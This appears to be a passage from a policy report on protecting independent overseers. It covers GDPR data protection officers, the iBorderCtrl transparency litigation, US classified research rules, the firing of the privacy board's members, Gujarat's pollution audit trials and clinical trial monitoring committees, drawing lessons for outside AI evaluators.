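The GDPR forbids employers from dismissing a data protection officer for doing the job, but this leaves a gap because an employer can give a different reason. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered a dismissal on other grounds in the *Leistritz* case in June 2022. A German company had dismissed its data protection officer, who also led its legal team, after less than a year, and said that it was reorganising and outsourcing both functions. German law goes further than the GDPR and lets an employer dismiss such an officer only for a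 serious reason. The company argued that this extra protection conflicted with EU law.

The court held that a country may protect data protection officers more strongly than the GDPR does, as long as this doesn't undermine the regulation's aims. A law would go too far if it prevented an employer from removing an officer who was no longer qualified or did not do the work. Germany's Federal Labour Court then ruled in the officer's favour. In a country without this stronger protection, the officer would have had to show that the reorganisation was a pretext, which is hard to prove.

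In *X-FAB Dresden*, a company had removed its data protection officer because it saw a conflict of interest with his other role as chair of its works council, the body that represents employees. The Court of Justice held in February 2023 that a conflict may exist when an officer's other duties include deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data, because the officer would then be checking his or her own decisions. It left the German courts to apply this test to the facts, and in June 2023 the Federal Labour Court decided that the two posts were normally incompatible.

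Under this test, a scientist who decides which faces a project will record should not also be the data protection officer who reviews the recordings, even if she knows the law well. The rulings also suggest protections that a law for AI companies might include. If California had protected employees who work with outside evaluators as Germany protects data protection officers, OpenAI would have needed a serious reason to dismiss Tomek Korbak, and would have had to defend that reason in court if he challenged the dismissal.

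#### What the officers told regulators

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, published a survey of data protection officers in January 2024. Twenty-five authorities had sent questionnaires to organisations and their officers during 2023, and they analysed more than 17,000 replies. Most of the officers said that they had the necessary skills, received regular training and took no instructions on how to do their work.

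The authorities also found organisations without a legally required officer, and officers without enough time, staff or money. Some officers had other duties that created conflicts of interest, and some did not report to top management. An officer with only half a day a week for the whole job is likely to be ineffective even if the employer obeys a statutory ban on giving the officer orders.

The replies probably make officers' situation look better than it is. Organisations and officers were answering regulators who could punish them, and officers who had neglected the job had little reason to admit it. The national authorities also used different methods to choose whom to survey, so the combined figures don't give a reliable rate for Europe. The survey asked about officers' working conditions, which don't show whether anyone followed their advice.

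The table below compares the three roles. A dash marks an open question.

| Question | Required ethics adviser | Project security officer | Data protection officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them? | Consortium | Consortium | The organisation |
| Who pays? | Project budget | — | The organisation |
| Who can overrule them? | Consortium on advice; Commission on the grant | Commission or its agency | Management on advice; national authority on the law |
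| Where can they escalate? | Commission or funding agency | — | Top management and national authority |
| What protects them from removal? | No specific rule in the guidance | No specific rule in the template | GDPR, and stronger national law in Germany |
| May they publish? | Only with written approval | Not part of the job | Not normally |

### iBorderCtrl and its ethics adviser

iBorderCtrl received €4.5 million from the EU, according to ARTICLE 19, an organisation that campaigns for free expression. It began in September 2016 under Horizon 2020 and was to last three years. One part of it was a system that would question travellers before they entered the EU and analyse tiny movements of their faces for signs of lying. The Research Executive Agency, which managed the grant, said that the project was testing technologies and was not meant to produce a working system for real customers.

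The published evidence for the lie detector was thin. Patrick Breyer (2019), the campaigner who took the agency to court, cited a paper on an experiment in which 30 people told the truth or lied about packing a suitcase. The system correctly classified 75.5% of the true answers and 73.6% of the false ones. If it classified travellers as accurately as it did single answers, and 100 in every 10,000 travellers were lying, it would catch about 74 liars and wrongly flag more than 2,400 honest people. An ethics adviser would need to ask what border guards would do with everyone it flagged.

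It is not publicly known whether the adviser asked this. The adviser wrote at least one report, which assessed the ethics and legality of the project's tools and methods. Breyer requested it and the project's other documents in November 2018. Of the 15 requested documents listed in the EU General Court's *Sentenza del Tribunale (Decima Sezione)* (2021), the agency refused 11 outright and released three in part, and one was already public.

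The 11 included all four documents on ethics: the adviser's first report, a paper on profiling and the risk of stigmatising people, an EU-wide legal and ethical review, and a document with details of the adviser. Two of the three documents that the agency released in part were plans for publicising the project. The agency said that releasing the ethics documents would harm the commercial interests of the consortium's members, but did not claim that it would help terrorists or smugglers.

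### What the courts decided in Breyer v REA

The EU's access law gives the public a right to documents held by EU bodies, with exceptions that include commercial interests. An overriding public interest can outweigh the commercial exception. Breyer, who became a member of the European Parliament in 2019, argued that the public had such an interest in a publicly funded lie detector that might violate people's rights.

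The General Court ordered the agency to hand over the confidential versions of the documents, which the court did not show to Breyer. Independent judges therefore read the ethics report, but their job was to decide who else could read it, not whether the lie detector was acceptable.

In December 2021 the General Court ruled partly in Breyer's favour. It held that the agency had failed to consider his request for documents about the project's authorisation, and it annulled several of the refusals. According to AI Regulation, a legal research site, the agency was wrong to deny him full access to the document on the adviser and partial access to the adviser's report, the profiling paper and the legal and ethical review. But the court accepted that commercial interests could justify withholding the rest, and it found no overriding public interest in disclosure.

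Breyer appealed on the last point and lost in September 2023. According to the law firm DeBandt's summary, *Breyer Case*, the Court of Justice accepted that EU funding for a new technology can create a genuine public interest in seeing the documents, but held that this was too general a reason to override commercial secrecy. It also thought that the normal publication of the project's results partly met the public's interest in the research.

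The Court of Justice corrected the General Court on two points. The General Court had reasoned that EU institutions and member states could ask for information about the results. The Court of Justice replied that this does not help the public, because the information stays confidential. The General Court had also relied on the consortium's duty to respect fundamental rights. The Court of Justice replied that having this duty does not show that the consortium has fulfilled it, and cannot justify withholding the documents that would let people check. Neither correction changed the result, because the General Court had included both arguments only for completeness.

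The second correction may be the most useful part of the judgment. Research bodies often answer ethical criticism by pointing to their ethics procedures, and the court has said that having a rule does not justify hiding whether people followed it. DeBandt calls the ruling a first step towards recognising an overriding public interest. ARTICLE 19 was disappointed by the ruling, with good reason where the documents themselves were concerned.

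Patrick Breyer's *Breyer's lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research* draws three principles from the case. Only the tools and technologies developed in a project can count as trade secrets, results are not automatically secret, and the public may request documents while a project is still running. These are gains because a consortium can no longer treat a general discussion of whether EU law allows lie detectors at borders as its commercial property.

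Breyer published the released documents, with large passages on law and ethics still blacked out. He says they prove everyone involved knew that using the lie detector would be illegal and unethical. If he is right, the people in charge received the warnings and continued the project. But he was a party to the case and a committed opponent of the technology. Researchers may also legitimately study something that nobody could yet lawfully use, and an adviser might have approved the experiment while opposing any use at real borders. The blacked-out passages might settle whether Breyer is right.

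### Ethics reports that the public cannot read

The adviser's report was confidential from the start, for reasons that had little to do with security. Under Horizon 2020, consortia marked restricted documents "confidential". Horizon Europe uses "sensitive" and adds a separate note if the reason is security, which lets outsiders distinguish security restrictions from commercial ones. The security experts do not examine claims of commercial secrecy, so the "sensitive" label receives less outside scrutiny than the security note.

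An adviser can be blunter in a private ethics report, and researchers can admit a mistake before the press reports it. The adviser can also explain what is wrong with an unpatented method without disclosing the method publicly. But a consortium that keeps the whole report secret can still tell the public that an independent adviser reviewed the project. People will tend to assume that the adviser approved, and the adviser may not correct them without permission.

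A better arrangement would divide the report in two, as in the airport example. The public part would list what the adviser examined and recommended, and whether the consortium agreed. A confidential annex would hold the technical details, and the adviser would tell readers whether anything in it changes the conclusions, as the evaluators' standard AEF-1 requires for redactions. For iBorderCtrl, the public part could have included whether the adviser thought a 30-person experiment was good enough, without explaining how the software analyses faces.

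Making part of an adviser's reports public would not need a new law. The experts who require an adviser already specify the subjects and dates of the reports, and they could add that one part must be public. The Commission's guidance also allows the funder to approve disclosure, apparently without the consortium's consent. Consortia already have to publicise their projects, which weakens any objection that competitors would learn what they were building.

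The courts are too slow to help people who need the adviser's conclusions in time to influence a project. iBorderCtrl was due to end in August 2019, nine months after Breyer's request. The first judgment came more than two years after that date, and the second more than four. The access law also allows a complaint to the European Ombudsman, which would be cheaper, but even a quick answer would come only after the agency had refused twice.

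### Whether advisers change projects

iBorderCtrl cannot show whether ethics advisers make a difference, since nobody outside can compare the full advice with what the consortium did. The Commission's figures on clearance don't answer the question either. They count how many projects received conditions, and a project can meet a condition to appoint an adviser without changing anything else.

The Commission could find out fairly easily whether advisers' recommendations lead to changes in experiments, because it already holds the documents. Each funded project has a dated plan, and projects with a required adviser also have a series of reports. A researcher with access to both could sample the recommendations and check whether the experiments changed afterwards. Under the guidance, advisers' reports should describe how the project met its ethical challenges and what part the adviser played.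 Those descriptions would be a useful starting point, though advisers may overestimate their own influence.

To estimate what would have happened without an adviser, the Commission could compare borderline cases. Some expert panels presumably decide only narrowly for or against requiring an adviser, and the projects in these two groups should be similar enough to compare. The Commission could count how many in each group later needed an ethics investigation or had to change their consent forms. Finding problems is part of an adviser's job, so a higher count in the projects with advisers would not necessarily mean worse research. Experts who do not know which projects had an adviser should therefore also inspect both groups.

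## Classified research in the United States

In American classified research, the government often pays for the work, decides what is secret and chooses who may check it. It can also decide how long those people keep their jobs. Rules written since the 1990s limit what officials may hide and give outsiders some say over secret experiments on people. They do much less to protect outsiders from dismissal. In January 2025, the government dismissed members of a privacy watchdog who had access to classified surveillance records.

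### The radiation experiments

During the Cold War, government agencies paid for and carried out experiments that exposed people to radiation, and in the 1940s doctors injected patients with plutonium. President Clinton appointed an advisory committee in 1994 to find out what had happened and why so much of it had stayed secret.

A 1947 memo from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over the wartime atomic bomb programme, told staff to classify documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", according to Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994). Officials said for decades that the secrecy only protected national security. Staff applied the memo's policy broadly. Notes published by the Department of Energy cite an official who observed in May 1947 that declassifiers were counting even routine health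 checks on plant workers as human experiments.

The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *National Security and Governmental Prestige* reports that in 1947 the Commission's medical board made informed consent one of the conditions for declassifying a secret experiment. The Commission then evidently relied on this condition to keep some experiments secret, so a rule meant to protect patients helped to hide experiments that had broken it. The Commission also barely circulated its consent requirements among its own researchers.

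Officials also kept information from the public without classifying it. After about 1950 they seldom classified the existence of a human radiation study, but they told participants in discussions of defence research to keep unclassified information from the press. Some used cover stories, including one for collecting the bones of stillborn infants. Presidential orders had limited classification to national security since 1951, but in the early 1970s officials reportedly still cited bad publicity as a reason to withhold details of the plutonium injections.

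The committee accepted that some of the secrecy was justified, but it criticized officials in those cases for giving little thought to when the secrecy should end and for often failing to keep records from which people could later learn what they had been exposed to. The Department of Energy reports that officials declassified about 7,000 documents for the inquiry. According to the American Institute of Physics, the committee also recommended compensation for people whose participation the government had concealed to avoid liability or embarrassment.

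### The 1997 memorandum

The committee found that the government could still conduct secret research on people, and thought such research should be a "rare event". It wanted an independent panel of outside experts and citizens, all with security clearances, to approve each project. President Clinton accepted most of its recommendations in *Strengthened Protections for Human Subjects of Classified Research* (1997), but not the independent panel. He left approval of each project to the existing institutional review boards, and ordered agencies to propose that each board reviewing classified work include a cleared member from outside government.

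A single outsider can easily be outvoted, so the memorandum gave every board member the right to appeal a project's approval. Appeals go first to the head of the agency sponsoring the research. If the agency head upholds the approval, the dissenter can appeal to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The director can decide the case or convene a new board made up entirely of nongovernmental members with security clearances.

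That last board would be close to the panel the committee wanted, but a dissenter gets it only if the director agrees. The first appeal is also weaker than it sounds, because it goes to the agency head, who under the same memorandum must already personally approve every classified project on people. Still, few outside observers have any right to take a disagreement as far as the White House, and the company panels at DeepMind Health and Axon had no comparable appeal.

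The memorandum also bars researchers from waiving consent. They must tell participants that the project is classified, what that means, and normally which agency is sponsoring it. The agency can withhold its name only if the study carries minimal risk and identifying it could compromise intelligence sources or methods.

Suppose an agency wants to use soldiers to test an AI system that predicts who will give away information under interrogation. The soldiers know they are in a classified study, but the agency does not want to tell them what the system predicts. The review board has to decide whether they can give valid consent without knowing. If they cannot, the agency must tell them or change the experiment. This power is useful because it lets the board consider the secrecy itself as part of the ethical question.

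Each agency also had to report its number of classified human studies and participants every year, and the White House was to publish the totals. These would show the public whether such studies were still rare without revealing what they were. Participants gained no right to sue if an agency ignored the memorandum.

The memorandum gave agencies a year to turn its proposals into binding regulations. The Common Rule, the human research regulation shared by federal agencies, underwent a major revision in 2017 but still has no special appeal process for classified studies. The Defense Department instead relies on an internal instruction, DoDI 3216.02, which follows much of the memorandum. The instruction bars researchers from waiving consent in classified studies, rules out expedited review and lets dissenting board members appeal. These rules are a real safeguard, but the department can rewrite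 an instruction more easily than a regulation.

Neither the instruction nor the memorandum covers most classified AI research. A team that tests whether a model can write malware has no human subjects, so it needs no review board. The 2017 revision also excludes authorised operational activities in support of national security missions, and each agency decides which activities qualify. If an agency tries out a surveillance model during a real operation, it may conclude that the trial is not research.

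### Security officers and outside directors

Companies that hold classified material must follow the industrial security rule, 32 CFR part 117. Each must have a senior management official who is accountable for security and cannot delegate that accountability. This person appoints a facility security officer, who runs the day-to-day protection of classified material, and an insider-threat official, who runs the programme for detecting employees who might leak or steal it. One employee can do both jobs.

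The company employs and pays these officers, and the rule does not protect them from dismissal the way European law protects data protection officers. Their independence comes instead from the company's duties to the government. A company must report any loss of classified material, suspicious contacts and adverse information about cleared employees, even if the report embarrasses it. A manager who tells the security officer to keep quiet puts the company's clearance at risk.

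These duties make the officer stricter with the company but, as in EU-funded projects, give the officer little reason to let an ethics observer in. Neither officer's job includes judging whether the research is acceptable. An insider-threat programme could make such judgement harder, because an engineer who discusses a safety problem with an outsider may look like a leaker. The rule does direct employees to government hotlines, where they can report security problems without going through their managers.

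Some foreign-owned companies must also accept outside directors, who come closer to being independent overseers. Their job is to keep the foreign owner away from classified information and from decisions about it. They must be government-approved American citizens with security clearances, normally without earlier ties to the company or its owner. The lighter form of agreement requires at least one outside director, while the stricter form, a special security agreement, requires that they outnumber the owner's representatives on the board.

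The company pays its outside directors, so they aren't financially independent of it. But they vote on the board, and the company cannot choose them without the government's consent. No outside evaluator at OpenAI or Anthropic has either advantage. The directors protect secrets rather than research subjects or the public, but Congress could use the same model for AI safety by requiring each leading AI company to have a few government-approved directors with a duty to hear evaluators whom the company had refused access.

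### The ban on classifying to conceal

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, forbids officials to classify information in order to hide violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. Classifying information for the reasons the Atomic Energy Commission gave in 1947 would break this rule. A person with lawful access who believes that a classification is improper may challenge it, and agencies may not retaliate. If the agency rejects the challenge, the person can appeal to a panel drawn from several departments.

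In the pathogen test at the start of the report, the observer wrote in their notes that the team had marked 70 refusals as wrong answers. If the work were classified and a security officer classified that sentence as secret, a cleared observer could challenge the decision. An observer at a private company has that right only if the contract grants it.

The ban is hard to enforce because an official can usually find a security reason for hiding something embarrassing. The committee on the radiation experiments could identify improper motives partly because officials had written them down, which an official who knows about the ban is unlikely to do. Some documents from the early 1950s gave public relations as a reason for secrecy about tests of human tissue for fallout. The committee had more trouble finding documents from the time that gave a national security reason, and surviving participants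 struggled to reconstruct one.

The number of formal challenges is weak evidence of how well the ban works. Few challenges could mean that officials classify carefully, or that people with clearances don't want to annoy the officials who can withdraw their clearances. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance. An agency may therefore be able to remove a cleared observer by withdrawing the observer's clearance, without a formal dismissal.

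### DARPA's ethics advisers

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, has brought ethics advisers into some of its AI programmes. One of these programmes, Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA), aimed to build autonomous systems that would help American ground troops in cities tell hostile people from everyone else before making contact. A mistake could get a civilian killed, so the ethical and technical questions were hard to separate.

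ASIMOV, a later programme, deals with ethics directly. Its researchers are trying to develop ways to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how well an autonomous system would handle it. The programme includes a group that advises on ethical, legal and societal implications.

Advisers can have more influence if they join while researchers are still choosing what to measure than if they review a finished tool, as the West Midlands committee did with the serious-violence model. They might persuade a team to count civilians wrongly flagged as well as fighters correctly identified. But they advise DARPA, which decides what to fund and whether to continue. DARPA does not appear to have published an assessment tracing a design change in either programme to its advisers.

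### The removal of the privacy board's members

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had much stronger legal standing than an advisory group inside a research programme. Congress created it after the 9/11 Commission recommended such a body. It reviews the government's counterterrorism work and advises the president and Congress. The president appoints its five members to six-year terms with the Senate's consent. Three members make a quorum.

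The board's members can review classified data. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that this access helped the board play a major role in exposing misuse of Section 702, a law that lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. The programme also collects messages from Americans who communicate with those foreigners, and the FBI has admitted improperly searching its data for information on people arrested during the 2020 racial justice protests.

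On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump returned to office, a White House personnel official emailed Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten to ask for their resignations within two days. They did not resign, and the White House dismissed them (JURIST, *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired*, 2025). A third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin, also lost her seat but did not join their lawsuit (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). That left the board with one member, Beth Williams, a Republican who had served in the Justice Department during Trump's first term.

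Williams kept her access, but without a quorum the board could not conduct official oversight. Its staff continued to publish under a policy the full board had adopted in October 2024 for periods without a quorum. In April 2026, shortly before Section 702 was due to expire, they issued a report that largely praised it. The FBI had searched Section 702 data for information on Americans more than 57,000 times in 2023, but only 5,518 times in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The staff warned that the FBI's reluctance to search might cause it to miss threats.

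The warning may be right, and an honest watchdog should be able to say that an agency has become too cautious. But critics could easily dismiss the report, and Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "a BethCLOB report". A full board could have reached the same conclusion with more credibility, because members of both parties could have read the classified evidence and dissented.

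#### The lawsuit

LeBlanc and Felten won at first. Judge Reggie Walton held in May 2025 that the president could remove them only for cause, writing that unlimited power to dismiss them would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). His order (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) barred the board from treating the two as removed.

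The D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended the order on 1 July. In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), three judges concluded that the government would probably win. They said that Congress must use very clear language to restrict the president's power to remove officials, and that the law that created the board contains no such language. Courts have sometimes inferred protection from removal for officials who decide cases, as judges do, but this board only analyses and advises. LeBlanc and Felten argued that their removal would leave the board without a quorum and unable to do its job. The judges noted that similar arguments had not persuaded the Supreme Court in another case.

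Walton's argument better describes the purpose of an outside observer, but under the appeals court's reading, a law that creates one needs to say when the president may remove the observer, even if the observer only gives advice. Fixed terms, a quorum and a Senate vote are not enough, though they may suggest that Congress wanted independence.

Even that sentence may no longer be enough. In October 2025 the appeals court put the case on hold to wait for *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025)). In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress could not limit the president's power to remove FTC commissioners, overruling a 1935 precedent that had protected members of such agencies. That October the justices declined to hear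 the case of a former member of the National Labor Relations Board, whose statute did contain an explicit protection (Proskauer, *End Of The Line* (2026)).

The privacy board differs from both agencies because it gives no orders to private parties. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court declined to define the limits of executive power. Congress may therefore still be able to protect members of a body that only investigates and advises from removal without cause, though the court also said it was overruling anything left of the 1935 decision. If Congress can do so, an observer with little power would be easier to protect than a powerful regulator.

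The case was still pending in November 2026. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that a lawyer for LeBlanc and Felten told the appeals court that Congress had shown it wanted the board to be independent by moving it out of the Executive Office of the President and deleting a crucial clause from its statute. No ruling seems to have followed yet. A victory would come too late to return one of the two men to his seat, since Walton's order let him serve until 29 January 2026 at the latest.

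#### Quorums and other protections

After *Slaughter*, Congress can still require a quorum. The Congressional Research Service explains that this can stop an agency from acting when too few members are in office, which gives the Senate some influence because it can refuse to confirm the president's nominees. A quorum rule may restrain a president who wants to use a regulator's powers, but it helps a president who wants less oversight from a watchdog, because the president can remove members until the quorum is gone. It would be safer to let any remaining member of a watchdog's board open an inquiry and obtain records, and to require a quorum only for reports issued in the board's name.

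Congress could also give the job to a body in its own branch, such as the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. The head of the office serves a 15-year term, and the president cannot dismiss them. But the office would still need access to the records. In 1993 it reported 13 occasions on which the government had deliberately released radiation into the environment. The Defense and Energy Departments later found far more when they searched their own files.

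## Evidence from pollution audits, clinical trials and ethicists placed in laboratories

Most of the cases so far do not show whether the organisation would have done the same thing without its observer. Researchers have come closer to an answer in fields with more organisations to compare or outcomes that are easier to count. Economists have run a randomised trial of pollution auditors in India, and doctors have decades of experience with outside committees that monitor clinical trials. Social scientists have also placed colleagues in laboratories to see whether regular conversations about ethics change the research, but these studies use much weaker methods.

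### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required its dirtier factories to hire outside auditors. An auditor visits the plant in three seasons, measures the pollution in its waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Under the original rules, the plant chose and paid the auditor. On paper, those rules also had safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports.

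Hardly anyone trusted the audit reports. According to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a plant could reportedly buy one for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), less than it cost to take the measurements. The regulator barely reviewed the audits because it thought they were inaccurate. Industry went to court to abolish them, complaining that the regulator did not follow them up.

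In 2009 the four economists and the regulator began a two-year experiment with all 473 plants that needed these audits in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions of Gujarat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the new system, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges, which did not compete for this work, repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements earned more.

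Towards the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for particles in chimney gases, but 59% of the repeat readings were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, which is low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious.

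The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). This result is less secure than the one on honesty. It rests mainly on water pollution, since the fall in air pollution could have been chance. It also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL,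 the four economists' research network, says that plants cut air and water pollutants by 28%, which makes the finding sound firmer than it is.

The cuts came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator enforced the limit, which gave the worst polluters the most to fear from honest reports. The regulator issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% where a plant exceeded it tenfold.

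Gujarat later adopted much of the new system. 3ie (2019), which supported the study, reports that the regulator approved random assignment, a fixed fee and expert rechecks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, so neither the auditor nor the regulator can influence the choice. The trial lasted two years, so it cannot show whether auditors stay honest for longer, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people who repeat the measurements might eventually collude with the auditors.

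### When telling the truth pays

An auditor has a financial reason to report truthfully when the expected penalty for lying exceeds what the auditor expects to lose by being honest. The expected penalty is the chance that a check exposes the lie, multiplied by what exposure would cost the auditor.

A plant whose waste water is over the limit might pay its auditor 24,000 rupees a year, the average price under Gujarat's old system. If there is a 75% chance that the plant will change auditors after an honest report, honesty costs the auditor an expected 18,000 rupees in lost business. An honest audit also requires travel, sampling and laboratory analysis, which Duflo and colleagues estimate at about 26,000 rupees, so the total cost of honesty is about 44,000 rupees. In this example, exposure for a false report would cost the auditor 150,000 rupees in future work, and the chance of exposure is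 1% without systematic checks and 20% with them.

| Arrangement | Expected penalty for lying (rupees) | Expected cost of honesty (rupees) | What pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant picks the auditor, few checks | 1,500 | 44,000 | Lying |
| Plant picks the auditor, 20% checked | 30,000 | 44,000 | Lying |
| Random assignment, few checks | 1,500 | 26,000 | Lying |
| Random assignment, 20% checked | 30,000 | 26,000 | Honesty |

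With random assignment, an honest auditor no longer loses 18,000 rupees of business, because the plant can't dismiss them. A lazy auditor could still collect the fee and make up the readings, so the checks are also needed. The 75%, the 1% and the 150,000 rupees are invented, and other values would give different results, but the example shows why the researchers introduced the changes together.

In the last row, honest reporting earns the auditor only 4,000 rupees more than dishonest reporting, so a bribe of 5,000 would reverse the result. The second-year bonus gave auditors more to lose, since those in the least accurate quarter earned 17,500 rupees less per audit than those in the most accurate half. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But the researchers did not randomise it separately, and they cannot say how much each part of the package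 contributed.

The trial gives only limited support to proposals to pay AI evaluators from a pooled fund, because it tested pooled payment only in combination with random assignment and repeat measurements. METR takes no fee for its risk assessments, so it already has some of the protection a pool would give. It still risks losing something like the 18,000 rupees, because a company can decline to invite it back. The expected penalty for an inaccurate report is close to zero, since nobody routinely repeats an AI evaluator's work.

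Some tests would be practical to repeat. In the pathogen example at the start of the report, a second team of biologists could regrade 40 of the 200 transcripts in the same locked room, without telling the first team which 40. The security officer would have to vet a few more people, but no transcript would leave the building. Repetition would not work for a judgement such as METR's that a risk is very low but not negligible, because no instrument can measure the right answer.

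The size of the improvement in Gujarat probably won't carry over to AI either. Many auditors there seem to have made numbers up, and there is no sign that the AI evaluators do this. METR and Redwood Research described a milder pressure at OpenAI, which affected judgement calls in their drafting. Repeat measurements would do little to reduce that pressure, though random assignment might help.

Random assignment is also harder with few evaluators. Forty-two audit firms worked in the Gujarat trial's first year, and more auditors volunteered than the researchers needed. An AI evaluator needs weeks to learn a company's systems, so randomly choosing a new evaluator for every test would waste much of the evaluators' time. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when auditors have a lot to learn about each client, which seems to be the case with AI companies.

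The fall in pollution depended on a regulator that punished plants. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off utilities at about 10% of the plants that submitted audits. An AI company that receives an accurate but unwelcome report usually faces no comparable penalty, so better evaluation might produce more honest reports without making the models safer.

### Why more inspections achieved little

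During the audit trial, the same economists tested the simpler idea of sending the regulator's own inspectors more often. J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes how they randomly assigned 481 of 960 heavily polluting plants to extra inspections. Each of the 481 was due at least one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a two-thirds chance of another in each later quarter. The regulator could not choose which of them received the extra visits.

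In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found that roughly doubling the number of inspections at these plants only slightly increased compliance. The extra inspections probably went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose where to go, it visited half of the plants less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten visits. Using a model of these decisions, Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection the regulator assigns reduces pollution three times as much as a random one. In a 2014 version of the paper, they estimated that an average inspection cost a plant about half as much in the treatment group as in the control group, because random visits were less likely to reach the extreme polluters that receive most of the penalties.

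Random selection therefore worked well for auditors, because plants could not choose lenient ones, but badly for inspections, because it sent inspectors to many plants with little to hide. Even the regulator's rough idea of where the problems were made its inspections much more useful than random ones. The regulator was not especially well informed, and the researchers think better monitoring would reduce pollution further.

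This suggests that AI companies should have less say over who evaluates them, and that evaluators should be freer to choose what they examine. METR's November agreement with OpenAI partly does this, since METR sets its own priorities within one large training run. Requiring the same number of outside tests for every model would repeat the mistake of the extra inspections, because scarce evaluators would be sent to a minor update while a riskier model, still in training, went unexamined.

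The inspection trial also suggests that the number of visits is a poor measure of oversight. A company could double its outside evaluations, and truthfully say so, without becoming noticeably safer.

### Committees that see a trial's secret results

Until a clinical trial ends, the people who run it are not supposed to know which treatment is doing better. If doctors heard that a new drug was ahead after 200 patients, they might refuse to enrol the next patient in case that patient got the old one, and the trial might never finish. But somebody has to check the results while the trial is running, because one of the treatments may be killing people.

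Trials solve this with a data monitoring committee, a small group of outsiders who see the interim results in confidence. *A pragmatic, multicentre, randomised controlled trial comparing stapled haemorrhoidopexy*, the plan for a British trial of two operations for haemorrhoids, withholds the results from the steering committee, the clinicians and all office staff except those who prepare the analyses. *Community health and medical provision*, the plan for a trial of newborn health, lets only the trial statistician prepare the analyses and see them before they go to the committee. The statistician is in effect a confidentiality officer, but withholds the results from the organisation's own managers and gives them to the outsiders.

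*Tranexamic acid for the prevention of postpartum bleeding in women with anaemia* describes a trial of a drug to prevent heavy bleeding after birth. A monitoring committee decides whether the people running the trial may see the results for each treatment. Its members are independent of the investigators, the regulators, the ethics committees and the sponsor responsible for the trial.

Conflict-of-interest rules in clinical trials can be strict. *Effects of midazolam on postoperative delirium in elderly patients undergoing spinal surgery* describes a committee of an anaesthetist, a statistician and a clinical ethicist from another hospital. Members may not have financial ties to the sponsor. They also may not have collaborated with the research team, or been a mentor or student of anyone on it, in the previous three years. They must report any new conflict within 48 hours or lose their place.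 By contrast, the checklist in AEF-1, the standard for AI evaluators, covers only current jobs.

While a trial is running, a monitoring committee usually advises the organisers only to continue, stop or change the protocol, without giving the figures behind its advice. Adding "the new drug looks promising" would reveal the results it is supposed to keep confidential. The organisers make the final decision, and the committee has no formal veto. In practice, though, the organisers would find it hard to explain to patients' families why they had carried on after the only people who knew the results told them to stop.

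### Stopping rules

A committee that looks at the results several times can easily stop a trial by mistake. Suppose that a drug has no effect at all, and the committee will declare a difference whenever chance alone would produce one so large only 5% of the time. If it looks once, it has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it looks five times at evenly spaced points and never adjusts its threshold, the chance rises to about 14%. (It does not reach 23%, as it would with five separate trials, because each look includes the earlier patients.)

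Committees avoid this by agreeing on a stricter threshold before they see any results. *The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART)*, a trial of drugs against blood clots in people who have had a brain haemorrhage, suggests a difference of at least three standard errors. A standard error is the typical size of a chance fluctuation in the result, and chance produces a difference that large only about once in 370 looks at the data. Four interim looks at this threshold would add at most about one percentage point to the risk of a false alarm, so the number of looks makes little difference.

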